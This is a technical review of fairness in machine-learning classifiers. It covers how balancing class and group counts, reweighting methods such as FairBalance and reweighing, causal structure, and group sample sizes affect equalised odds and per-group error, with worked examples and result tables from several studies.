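A classifier trained on balanced data has to work in a population that isn't balanced. If it satisfies equalised odds on the balanced data, it still does in the population, because the true positive rate is calculated only from positives and the false positive rate only from negatives. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved this in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* for any fixed classifier and any change in the groups' base rates, provided that the distribution of features within each class of each group stays the same. Random copying, random discarding and reweighting meet this requirement, apart from sampling error. Synthetic examples may not, because interpolation changes that distribution.

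Other properties do change with the base rates. In the worked example, the classifier trained on equal classes labels half of each group positive in the balanced data, and 84% of these positive labels are correct. In the original population, it labels 30% of group b positive, and only 57% of these positive labels are correct. Its predicted probabilities for group b are too high in that population.

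Asiaee and Aryan showed that a classifier with useful predictions can satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of base rates only if the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. Someone who wants demographic parity therefore has to adjust the classifier to the population where it will operate, but for equalised odds they can train at any convenient common base rate.

### The FairBalance weights

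The argument from Bayes' rule concerns the best possible classifier. Yu and colleagues took a different route to a similar conclusion, starting from the equations that a fitted logistic regression has to satisfy. Their method, FairBalance, gives each example in group g and class y the weight

w(g, y) = n(g)/n(g, y),

which is the size of the group divided by the size of the cell. On Adult, with groups defined by sex alone, the weights are 9.15 for high-earning women, 1.12 for low-earning women, 3.29 for high-earning men and 1.44 for low-earning men. Each cell's total weight equals the size of its group, so the classes are equal within each sex, and there are still two men for every woman. A variant uses 1/n(g, y) instead, which gives every cell the same total weight and so achieves full count balance.

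The theory concerns average scores. Let m₁ be the average predicted probability among a group's positives and m₀ the average among its negatives. Let W₁ and W₀ be the total weights of the same two cells. Suppose that the weighted residuals (predicted probability minus true class) add up to zero within each group. The positives' residuals add up to −W₁(1 − m₁) and the negatives' to W₀m₀, so

W₁(1 − m₁) = W₀m₀, or W₁/W₀ = m₀/(1 − m₁).

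Yu and colleagues derived two results from this equation:

- A necessary condition for equalised odds: if m₁ and m₀ are each the same in every group, then m₀/(1 − m₁) is too, and so is W₁/W₀. The weighted class ratios must therefore be equal across groups.
- A sufficient condition for a zero average odds difference: if W₁ = W₀ in every group, then m₁ + m₀ = 1 in every group. The average odds difference is half the difference between these sums, so it is zero.

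Reweighing meets the necessary condition because it gives every group the same class ratio as the whole training set. FairBalance, its variant and the balancing step of Fair-SMOTE meet both conditions.

The claim that the condition is necessary holds only for models whose residuals sum to zero within each group. Even among those, a perfect classifier is an exception, because it satisfies equalised odds under any weights. In the worked example, a logistic regression that uses only x satisfies equalised odds on untreated data, even though the class ratios are 1 in group a and ¼ in group b. Its residuals don't sum to zero within each group, because it predicts too few positives in group a and too many in group b.

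The sufficient condition doesn't guarantee equalised odds, because gaps of opposite sign can still cancel. For example, a model would meet the condition if its averages for the two classes were 0.7 and 0.3 for men, and 0.5 and 0.5 for women.

### When residuals cancel within each group

Fitting the intercept of a logistic regression makes the residuals add up to zero over the whole dataset. The proofs also require them to add up to zero in each group, which Yu and colleagues infer from an assumption that the groups' data distributions are independent. But independence doesn't guarantee this, because one group's residuals can add up to +100 and the other's to −100. In the intercept-only model of Adult, for example, the men's and women's residuals had equal and opposite sums.

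The step is valid if the features include a group indicator, a column with the value 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The gradient for that column's weight is the sum of the group's weighted residuals, and it is zero at the minimum. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives this result for every category of a categorical feature in the model. The result depends on the curve used to turn features into a probability. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves that the residuals add up to zero with the standard curve for each kind of outcome, which is the logistic curve for yes-or-no outcomes, and that they generally don't with other curves.

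Regularisation also breaks the equality. With a penalty of (λ/2)θ² on the indicator's weight θ, the group's residuals add up to −λθ. If λ and θ are both 1, the average residual has a magnitude of 0.0001 in a group of 10,000 examples and 0.02 in a group of 50.

Having two protected attributes causes a further difficulty. Yu and colleagues balance the classes within every combination of attributes, such as white women, but their model has only one indicator for sex and another for race. The residuals must then add up to zero for men, for women, for white people and for non-white people, but their totals can still be +100 for white men, −100 for white women, −100 for non-white men and +100 for non-white women. Adding an indicator for one of the combinations would rule this out.

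Yu and colleagues' results on the training data match this account. The average odds difference calculated from scores was 0.00 on all four datasets with one protected attribute, and 0.01 or 0.02 on three of the four datasets with two. The missing indicator is a more direct explanation for these small deviations than correlation between the attributes, which they suggest as a possible cause.

### From average scores to decisions

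Equal average scores don't guarantee equal error rates after a cutoff. Suppose three positives in group a have scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, and three in group b each have a score of 0.60. Both averages are 0.60, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the classifier correctly labels only one of the three in group a and all three in group b.

This happened on a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, with sex and age as the protected attributes. Yu and colleagues report the maximum average odds difference, which is half the gap between the highest and lowest TPR + FPR among the groups. Under FairBalance, it fell from 0.08 to 0.01 when calculated from average scores, but rose from 0.06 to 0.13 when calculated from decisions. The largest gap in true positive rate, also calculated from decisions, rose from 0.04 to 0.17. Overfitting can't explain these increases, because the two decision-based measures were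 about as high on the training data, at 0.12 and 0.17.

Equalising class numbers did harm on this dataset, probably because the positive class, clients who did not default, makes up about 78% of the total. An untreated model labels most people positive, so its decisions can differ little between groups. Balancing the classes moves typical scores towards 0.5, where small differences between groups change many decisions. Reweighing, which gave every group the same class ratio but kept positives at about 78%, helped. Its maximum average odds difference was 0.05 and its largest gap in true positive rate was 0.01, with no loss of accuracy.

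The guarantee also weakens on new data. On a heart disease dataset with 297 patients, the maximum average odds difference from scores was 0.00 on the training data and 0.05 on the test data. On German Credit, with 1,000 applicants, it rose from 0.02 to 0.09. On a bank's marketing campaign data, with 45,211 records, it rose only from 0.00 to 0.01.

### Results on eight datasets

Yu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on eight datasets. For each, they made 30 random splits into 70% training data and 30% test data, and reported the median result. The maximum average odds difference in decisions on the test data was:

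| | Untreated | Reweighing | FairBalance | Variant with equal group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Heart disease | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Bank marketing | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Credit card default | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| School grades, Portuguese | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
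| School grades, mathematics | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The largest reductions were on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. No method made much difference on the mathematics grades, where the base rates were already nearly equal, as expected from Bayes' rule. Across the eight untreated datasets, violations of equalised odds were generally larger where base rates differed more, but eight datasets are too few to establish much on their own.

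Two methods that remove suspicious training examples without equalising the class ratios had little effect. The deletion step of Fair-SMOTE, used alone, left the figure for Adult at 0.14 and reduced the figure for COMPAS only from 0.31 to 0.27. Fairway, which trains a separate model on each group and keeps only the examples on which the models agree, reached 0.13 on Adult and 0.25 on COMPAS.

On Adult, FairBalance reduced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.81, while reweighing reduced it only to 0.84. Both methods still ranked people almost as well as before, since the chance that a random high earner scored above a random low earner fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. Most of FairBalance's loss in accuracy came from labelling more people as high earners when 76% of the population are low earners. In the worked example, accuracy also falls more with equal classes than with classes at the overall base rate.

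### Mixed results on true positive rates

The largest gap in true positive rate between any two groups gives a less favourable picture of FairBalance:

| | Untreated | Reweighing | FairBalance | Variant with equal group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Heart disease | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Bank marketing | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
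| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Credit card default | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| School grades, Portuguese | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| School grades, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Reweighing reduced the gap on all eight datasets. FairBalance reduced it on six and made it much wider on the credit card default dataset. Yu and colleagues also ranked the methods by the gap in average scores among positives, counting two methods as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant and at least medium in size. Reweighing ranked first or joint first on six datasets, the balancing step of Fair-SMOTE on five and FairBalance on four. When they ranked the methods by the average odds difference in scores, FairBalance was first or joint first on all eight.

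Equal class weights force the two gaps behind the average odds difference to cancel, which gives FairBalance an advantage on this measure that has little to do with fairness. Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance partly because they regard this as the more comprehensive measure. We can estimate the effect on Adult from the equation for W₁/W₀. Under FairBalance, the largest gap in average score among positives was 0.09, so the gap among negatives should be about 0.09 in the opposite direction. Under reweighing, the gap among positives was 0.12 and the class ratio is 0.315, so the gap among negatives should be 0.315 × 0.12, or about 0.04.

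The mean of the two absolute gaps is then about 0.09 for FairBalance and 0.08 for reweighing, so the methods are roughly equally fair in their scores. The average odds difference makes FairBalance look fairer, because it is 0.02 for FairBalance and 0.04 for reweighing. The same calculation predicts ½ × (0.12 − 0.04) = 0.04 for reweighing, which matches the measured value. FairBalance still has an advantage in decisions on Adult, where its largest gap in true positive rate was half that of reweighing.

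By Bayes' rule, we would expect reweighing to equalise odds too, so its remaining gap of 0.17 on Adult needs another explanation. A likely one is that the distribution of features among high earners differs between groups.

### Whether group sizes matter

FairBalance and its variant both give the classes equal weight within each group. They differ only in whether larger groups keep their larger total weight, so comparing them tests whether also equalising group sizes helps. On Adult, the maximum average odds difference was 0.03 with the original group sizes and 0.05 with equal ones. Both methods had a largest gap in true positive rate of 0.08 and an accuracy of 0.81.

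On the other datasets, neither method was consistently better. Keeping the original group sizes gave a lower average odds difference on COMPAS and German Credit and a higher one on heart disease and credit card default. The two methods' results differed by 0.03 or less, which is small compared with the variation between random splits. Once the classes are equal within each group, also making the groups equal in size has no clear benefit.

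Giving a small group more total weight moves the parameters the groups share towards values that suit that group, which could help if it needs different values from the other groups. It also makes the fit depend more on a small number of people.

With groups defined by sex alone, the formula (Σw)²/Σw² implies that Adult's 48,842 records give about as much precision as 45,600 equally weighted records under reweighing, 29,700 under FairBalance and 20,500 under the variant. Equalising the sexes after equalising the classes therefore loses nearly a third of the remaining precision and adds no information about high-earning women.

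## When groups differ in more than their base rates

Equal class ratios lead to equal error rates if, within each class, the features have the same distribution in both groups. In real data, these distributions often differ between groups. Two changes to the earlier worked example show what can go wrong when they do. As before, a single feature x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each cell. Unless stated otherwise, all four cells have the same number of training examples.

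### One group is harder to classify

Suppose x is less informative about group b. In group a, positives are still centred on 1 and negatives on −1, but in group b they are centred on 0.5 and −0.5. The best cutoff is 0 in both groups, whether or not the classifier knows which group a person belongs to:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
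| Group b | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The true and false positive rates each differ by 15 percentage points between the groups, but in opposite directions. The average odds difference is therefore zero, even though the classifier is wrong about members of group b nearly twice as often.

Other class ratios can close the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates, but not both. If the classifier takes group as an input, training it on data in which 62% of group b are positive moves that group's cutoff to −0.5. This raises group b's true positive rate to 0.84, the same as group a's, but also raises its false positive rate to 0.50. Someone who wants only equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) would therefore need different class ratios for the two groups here.

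No useful pair of cutoffs satisfies equalised odds, because at every false positive rate the classifier can identify more of the positives in group a than in group b. Satisfying it with this feature requires making the classifier worse for group a, for example by reversing 22% of its decisions there at random. A more informative feature for group b would make this unnecessary.

*Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) studies how the difficulty of the task in each group interacts with under-representation. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that equal group shares don't always give the fairest model, because the task can be harder in one group than in another.

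### One group's features are shifted

Now suppose x is equally informative about both groups but is centred half a point lower in group b, at 0.5 for positives and −1.5 for negatives. This could happen if x is a test score and members of group b score lower for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

A classifier that can't see the group has to use one cutoff for everybody. With equal cells, the best shared cutoff is −0.25, halfway between the ideal cutoffs of 0 for group a and −0.5 for group b. Both rates are then 12 points lower in group b. If the groups differ in size, while each still has as many positives as negatives, the cutoff moves towards the ideal one for the larger group. Each cell in the last three columns gives the value for group a, then for group b:

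| Group b's share of the data | Shared cutoff | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.10 | 0.86, 0.72 | 0.18, 0.08 | 0.84, 0.82 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.89, 0.77 | 0.23, 0.11 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| 80% | −0.40 | 0.92, 0.82 | 0.28, 0.14 | 0.82, 0.84 |

Equal group sizes give both groups the same balanced accuracy here, but they don't give equalised odds. The average odds difference is 0.12 in all three rows. Any shared cutoff leaves the true and false positive rates lower in group b, because x is lower there among both positives and negatives.

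Letting the classifier see the group solves the problem. With equal class ratios, it uses a cutoff of 0 for group a and −0.5 for group b, and both groups have rates of 0.84 and 0.16, whatever their sizes. A logistic regression does this by adding 1 to the log-odds of everyone in group b. This classifier is fair because it puts a sizeable weight on the group, so the small weight on gender that Dablain and colleagues reported in 2024 isn't a reliable sign of fairness.

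A group column can't always help this much. For features that follow bell curves, *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) gives an exact condition under which the best classifier that knows the group has equal error rates across groups at every cutoff on its predicted probability. If the positives and negatives in a group have the same standard deviation, the condition reduces to equal base rates and equal separation between the classes, where separation is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation. The separation is 2 for both groups when one is only shifted, but 2 and 1 when one is harder to classify.

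In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analysed how group sizes affect classifiers that aren't given group membership. Increasing group b's share raises the predicted odds exactly where a member of group b is more likely to be positive than a member of group a with the same features. In the shifted example, someone with x = −0.25 has a 62% chance of being positive in group b and a 38% chance in group a. More data from group b therefore raises predictions near the cutoff, and the classifier finds more of that group's positives.

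They proved that, under certain conditions, unequal group sizes alone widen the gap in true positive rate, by an amount at least proportional to how far the larger group's share exceeds one half. But the theorem covers only the true positive rate. In the example, raising group b's share from 20% to 50% narrows that gap from 14 points to 12 but widens the gap in false positive rate from 10 to 12. The effect can also weaken or reverse if group b has a lower base rate, because its members near the cutoff are then less likely to be positive.

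Ma and colleagues also note that making all cells equal in size does not equalise the distributions of features inside them, so a gap can remain however much data there is. They therefore treat full count balance as a benchmark and propose using cross-validation to search for better cell sizes.

### Causal conditions for balancing to work

Whether features look alike within a class depends on how the data came about. Schrouff and colleagues describe this with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. They analyse joint balancing, which replaces the original distribution P of features X, class Y and group Z with

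Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z) × P(Y) × P(Z).

This is the same reweighting as before, written to show that it leaves the distribution of features in each cell unchanged.

The features can be divided into three kinds. When the task is to name the animal in a wildlife photograph and the groups are habitats, the animal's shape is a class feature, the snow or grass behind it is a group feature, and its fur colour is an entangled feature because it depends on both the animal and the habitat. The aim is a model that relies only on class features, so that its accuracy stays the same when the association between class and group changes.

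Joint balancing achieves this aim under two conditions, both of which the shopping-habit example met. The first is that, within each class, the class features are unrelated to the group. The second is that, within each group, all other features are unrelated to the class and to the class features.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also concern the best possible model, and a network that has learned poor internal features can still fail when the data meet both. Schrouff and colleagues applied them to four causal structures:

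- Spurious cue: a hidden influence makes class and group occur together. The class causes the class features, and the group causes the group features. Both conditions hold.
- Features that cause the class: a hidden influence again links class and group, but the class features are now causes of the class instead of effects. Within a class, they are usually related to the group, so balancing may fail.
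- Additional hidden cue: another factor, which the developer hasn't balanced, is associated with class and group and leaves its own mark on the features. Within a group, that mark still predicts the class.
- Entangled features: class and group jointly cause a feature, so within a group it still predicts the class.

### Results for the four structures

Schrouff and colleagues built an experiment for each structure. Three used the handwritten digits with coloured noise. The colour was the group, except in the entangled version, where it depended on both group and class. The other experiment used Amazon reviews, and the classifier had to predict from the text whether readers had rated a review helpful. The researchers marked the group by adding one of two suffixes to common words such as "the" and "my".

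The "familiar data" column gives accuracy on data with the same associations as the model's own training data. The columns after it use test data in which class and group are unrelated. The gap is the average difference between the groups' mean outputs within each class.

| Structure | Training data | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy without the association | Accuracy in worst cell | Equalised-odds gap |
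|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | Untreated | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Spurious cue | Jointly balanced | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Features cause class | Equal class totals | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Features cause class | Jointly balanced | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Additional hidden cue | Jointly balanced | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Entangled features | Jointly balanced | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

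With the reviews, joint balancing made the model much fairer, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 0.66 to 0.57, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a large loss. However, the model trained on equal class totals could use the suffix as a shortcut on data like its own, so the comparison isn't like for like. When both models were tested on the same data without the association, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate. Both models were also poor at predicting helpfulness, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much balancing would reduce the accuracy of a model that works well.

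The additional cue was a green cross, which appeared on one side of the image for 80% of the low digits but only 10% of the high ones. Balancing colour against class didn't remove this pattern, and the model relied on the cross. Its accuracy fell by 12 points on images where the cross was uninformative. The unfairness was milder, with a gap of 0.09. One reason may be that balancing had weakened the correlation between the cross and the colour from −0.60 to −0.16.

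A developer who knew about the cross could balance it too, but that would double the number of cells from four to eight. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), this fragmentation can be severe when data are limited. With five two-valued cues and two classes there are 64 cells, and the rarest combinations may have no examples.

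Balancing can fail completely when a feature entangles the label with group membership. Suppose x is 1 for anyone who is positive, belongs to group 1, or both, and 0 for everyone else. If each combination of group and label has the same number of people, two-thirds of those with x = 1 are positive and nobody with x = 0 is, so the best classifier labels everyone with x = 1 positive. It correctly labels every positive in both groups, but its false positive rate is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0.

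The digit experiment used the same rule to set the colour of the noise. In the test images, the colour depended only on the group, so high digits from one group had a colour that marked low digits during training, and the model apparently misclassified all of them. The worst-cell accuracy of zero therefore overstates the effect of entanglement alone.

The two aims in the table, stable accuracy and equal error rates, are closely connected. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proves that a fixed classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly when its overall true and false positive rates don't change as the mix of groups within each class changes. The overall true positive rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the positives, so it can stay constant only if those rates are equal. In the shifted example with equal cells, the overall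 true positive rate rises from 0.83 when half the positives come from each group to 0.88 when 90% come from group a.

### Balancing is not the same as deleting a causal link

It is tempting to think that balancing cuts the link between group and class and leaves everything else alone. Schrouff and colleagues proved that this is false in general. Suppose two groups of reviewers are equal in size and half of each group's reviews are well written. The share of reviews that readers rate helpful depends on both the writing and the group:

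| | Well written | Poorly written | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Group 2 | 60% | 10% | 35% |

Joint balancing makes ratings independent of group by giving each helpful review from group 1 a weight of 0.77 and each unhelpful one a weight of 1.43. In group 2 the weights are swapped. But group 1's helpful reviews are mostly well written, so reducing their weight also reduces the share of well-written reviews in that group, from 50% to 42%. In group 2 the share rises to 58%, so writing quality is now associated with group. Actually removing the group's influence on ratings would have left both shares at 50%.

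Balancing also doesn't help the classifier here. The best rule before and after balancing is to label well-written reviews helpful. This rule has a true positive rate of 0.69 in group 1 and 0.86 in group 2, and false positive rates of 0.14 and 0.31. Readers were harder on group 2, so its reviews needed better writing to be rated helpful, and a larger share of those rated helpful are well written. After balancing, all four combinations of group and label have equal weight, yet both rates still differ between the groups by about 16 percentage points.

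The simulations by Ionescu and colleagues have a similar structure, with the group and unrelated features both affecting the outcome, but reweighing helped a lot there. With logistic regression and a minority group making up 20% of the data, reweighing reduced the gap in false negative rate from 15.8 to 2.6 percentage points when the minority had the lower base rate, and from 10.3 to 2.1 when it had the higher one. So balancing can leave only a small gap even when the data violate the causal conditions.

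Much of this improvement came from making predictions worse for one group. When the minority had the higher base rate, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This rise accounted for 74% of the reduction in the gap. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

Reweighing harms the minority more because it moves both groups' predicted odds towards those of the whole population, which are closer to the majority's. The log-odds of the group with the higher base rate fell by 0.26 when it was the minority and by 0.07 when it was the majority. With a decision tree, the false negative rate of the minority with the higher base rate was almost the same as the majority's before reweighing and 4.3 points higher afterwards.

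### Why balancing can clash with regularisation

Developers sometimes balance the data and also add a fairness penalty to the loss. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is larger when the distributions of model outputs differ more between groups. One version compares the groups' outputs overall, and another compares them within each class.

In the review example, a penalty on overall differences between the groups makes sense before balancing. Good writing is equally common in both groups, so the penalty discourages the model from using the suffix but not the writing. After balancing, good writing is more common in group 2, so the penalty also discourages the model from using the writing.

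The experiment on Amazon reviews had the same outcome. Without balancing, a medium or strong penalty made accuracy nearly constant regardless of how strongly group and class were associated. On jointly balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy depend more on the association, and accuracy was lower overall at similar penalty strengths. When features cause the class, Schrouff and colleagues therefore advise using the penalty without first balancing the data.

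When the class causes the features, the suitable penalty compares outputs within each class, and in theory balancing doesn't interfere with it. Adding a moderate penalty to balanced data markedly improved accuracy in the worst cell with entangled digits, but reduced it to chance with the green cross. The model probably relied on the cross alone, although the digits' shapes should have been safe to use.

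These different reactions can help a developer find out why balancing has failed. On CelebA's hair-colour task, balancing had left a gap of 0.125. Pretraining the network on a large general image collection raised accuracy from 0.84 to 0.87 but barely changed the gap, so weak internal features were probably not the main cause. A within-class penalty on the unbalanced data reduced the gap to 0.001, but accuracy in the worst cell was only 0.15, compared with 0.67 with balancing. Schrouff and colleagues concluded that another cue was probably involved.

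### Using the conditions in practice

People can disagree about the goal before they choose any method. If we set the base rates in the shifted example to 50% for group a and 27% for group b, the shift and the difference in base rates cancel, so people with the same x have the same chance of being positive in either group. The most accurate classifier then uses a cutoff of 0 for everybody. Its true positive rate is 0.84 for group a and 0.69 for group b, and its false positive rate is 0.16 for group a and 0.07 for group b.

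Balancing the classes within each group and including a group column would equalise the rates by lowering group b's cutoff to −0.5. But the classifier would then give a positive label to some members of group b with as little as a 27% chance of being positive, and a negative label to members of group a with the same x and the same chance.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real disparities between groups. They examined six ways in which groups can differ. An ideal model trained on untreated data was guaranteed to have equal error rates in only one of them, where the groups differ in base rate but not in features within each class. Even then, the guarantee held only if the model didn't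 use group membership. They object to equalised odds as a goal, so better balancing wouldn't answer their objection.

Applying the causal conditions also requires knowing the causal graph, which Alloula and colleagues consider difficult in practice. Learning the graph from data may not be enough. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) searched for small changes to a causal graph under which established fairness methods fail, and found two equivalent graphs with different fairness outcomes. Graphs are usually called equivalent when they imply the same statistical independences, and observational data can't show which of two such graphs is right.

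A developer can still check whether the groups have similar features within each class. Alloula and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, the largest difference between two groups in the share of members whose features fall in any given set of values. If the distance is at most 0.05 in both classes, no classifier that uses only those features can have a gap of more than 5 percentage points in either error rate. In the shifted example, the distance is 0.20 and the gaps with equal cells are 12 percentage points.

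Balancing can work even when the distance is large. In the digit experiment with the spurious cue, colour revealed the group perfectly, so the distance was 1, its maximum. Balancing still worked because the network learned to ignore the colour.

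## How many examples each group needs

Balancing the classes within each group can leave the groups unequal in size, as Fair Oversampling does on Adult, so the hypothesis that equal numbers suffice holds only if this difference is harmless. Bayes' rule supports that view, and FairBalance did about as well with unequal group sizes as with equal ones. But the argument from Bayes' rule applies to the best possible classifier, and a learner needs enough data to approach it. A small group may have too few examples for the learner to pick up what is particular to that group. The number needed varies greatly from one group to another.

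### A formula for each group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled how a group's error depends on its own number of examples and on the total. For a group g that supplies n_g of the n examples, their formula is

error of g ≈ σ_g²/n_g^p + τ_g²/n^q + δ_g.

The first term shrinks as the group's own count grows, and the second shrinks as the total count grows, whichever group the extra examples come from. The constant δ_g is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the two terms shrink, and σ_g² and τ_g² set their scale.

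If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' examples are useless and τ_g is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model reflects this, only the total matters and σ_g is zero. Most tasks lie somewhere between these extremes. Take a linear regression with d features in which two groups share all the slopes but have different intercepts. The expected squared error for group g is the noise variance multiplied by

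1 + 1/n_g + (a term of order d/n).

Data from every group help estimate the slopes, but only a group's own data help estimate its intercept. With 100 examples from the group, estimating the intercept adds 1% to the unavoidable error, and with 1,000 it adds 0.1%. Increasing a group from 1,000 examples to match another group's 10,000 would therefore barely reduce its error.

Adding a group column to the features solved the problem of shifted features in the earlier example, but in experiments by Rolf and colleagues, it sometimes made results even worse for groups with very small shares of the data. They suspect that the model had too few examples from these groups to learn its group-specific part.

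### Shares that minimise the average error

Suppose a developer can collect n examples and wants the lowest average error across the population. Let γ_g be the group's prevalence, meaning its share of the population. Because n is fixed, only the first term of the formula depends on how the developer divides the examples, so the quantity to minimise is

Σ γ_g × σ_g²/n_g^p.

At the best allocation, replacing an example from one group with one from another brings no gain, so the benefit of one more example must be the same for every group. For group g, that benefit is p × γ_g × σ_g²/n_g^(p+1), so the best n_g is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). If σ is the same for every group, each group's best share is proportional to its prevalence raised to the power 1/(p+1).

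For a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with p = 1, the shares are in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3. The minority should supply 25% of the data. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 10 in both groups, the first term adds the following to each error rate, in percentage points:

| Minority's share of the data | Added error, minority | Added error, majority | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
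| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Equal counts do no better on average here than copying the population's proportions, although they help the minority far more. A smaller exponent brings the minority's best share of the examples closer to its prevalence. With p = 0.5, that share is 19%. A harder task for the minority raises its best share further above prevalence. With p = 1, the best share is 40% if the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, and it reaches 50% only if the minority's σ² is nine times as large.

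All this applies to collecting new records. Suppose the developer already has 100 minority and 900 majority records, and deletes 600 majority records to raise the minority's share to 25%. The minority's added error stays at 10 points because it still has 100 records, but the majority's triples to 3.3 points.

### Shares that protect the worst-off group

Someone concerned with fairness may prefer to minimise the error of whichever group has the highest error. If the groups differ only in σ, this requires

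n_a/n_b = (σ_a²/σ_b²)^(1/p).

The counts should be equal only if the groups are equally hard to learn. If p is 0.5 and σ² is twice as large in group a, that group needs four times as many examples.

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, derived a similar rule for noisy labels. In their model, people above some cutoff on a single feature are positive, but random noise shifts the feature before it determines the recorded label. The noise has standard deviation s₀ in one group and s₁ in the other. The proof estimates a separate cutoff for each group, and the expected difference between the groups' error rates is

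√(2/π) × (s₀/√n₀ − s₁/√n₁).

This is zero when n₀/n₁ = s₀²/s₁². If one group's labels are twice as noisy as the other's, the noisier group should get 800 of 1,000 examples. The theorem covers only the error from putting the cutoff in the wrong place. Noise also makes some labels unpredictable even with the right cutoff, and more examples can't remove that error.

When the unavoidable errors differ, equalising the groups' total errors can raise one group's error much more than it lowers the other's. Suppose σ² is 10 and p is 1 in both groups, but δ is 10% in group a and 5% in group b. With 500 examples each, the error rates are 12% and 7%. Minimising the worse-off group's error with the same 1,000 examples requires about 838 from group a and 162 from group b, which gives both groups an error of 11.2%. This lowers group a's error by 0.8 percentage points and raises group b's by 4.2.

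Adding examples from a group doesn't fix systematic labelling errors, because the new examples can be mislabelled too. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes networks trained to classify breast density on mammograms, with simulated mislabelling in one group. The effect on the networks' internal features depended on the group's relative size and on how easily the networks could tell the groups apart. When the mislabelled group was the majority and its images were distinguishable, the true positive rate for that group was 0.898 if the researchers chose the cutoff using correct labels, but 0.518 if they used the biased ones.

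### How much the groups' own data matter in practice

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets by training models with many different group sizes. In one dataset, CIFAR-4, the task is to say whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or by land. The groups are animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars), with the same mix of classes in each. The second term was essentially zero for both groups, so examples of one group helped little with the other. Doubling the number of animals reduced the own-count term for animals by 28%. Group sizes therefore matter in this dataset even though the class ratios are equal.

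On Adult, the exponent for women's own records was only 0.018, so doubling the number of those records would reduce that term of the error by about 1%. Doubling the number of men's records would reduce the corresponding term by 14%. The figure for women is very uncertain, because such a slow decline was hard to distinguish from a constant error with the available data.

The average error for the whole population varied little over a wide middle range of group shares in the training set. It rose sharply on CIFAR-4 when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and on a skin-lesion dataset when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Individual groups' errors could vary much more within the middle range, so the average is a poor guide to fairness. Weighting scarce groups more heavily helped most at extreme shares. It had little effect with random forests on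 the Adult dataset, and it increased the error with logistic regression on book reviews.

A developer could fit the formula to a small pilot sample and use it to plan further data collection. Rolf and colleagues tried this with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres. The recommended shares gave a lower error in the genre with the higher error than equal or population shares did, without increasing the average error. But over ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for the next 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for the next 40,000.

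*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) compares a method based on scaling laws with Grad, which calculates analytically how to change the groups' shares. The scaling-law method needed five training runs for each estimate, while Grad needed no extra runs. On a synthetic version of a bird-photograph dataset, Grad gave higher accuracy both on average and in the worst group. Its recommended changes don't always bring the groups closer to equal size.

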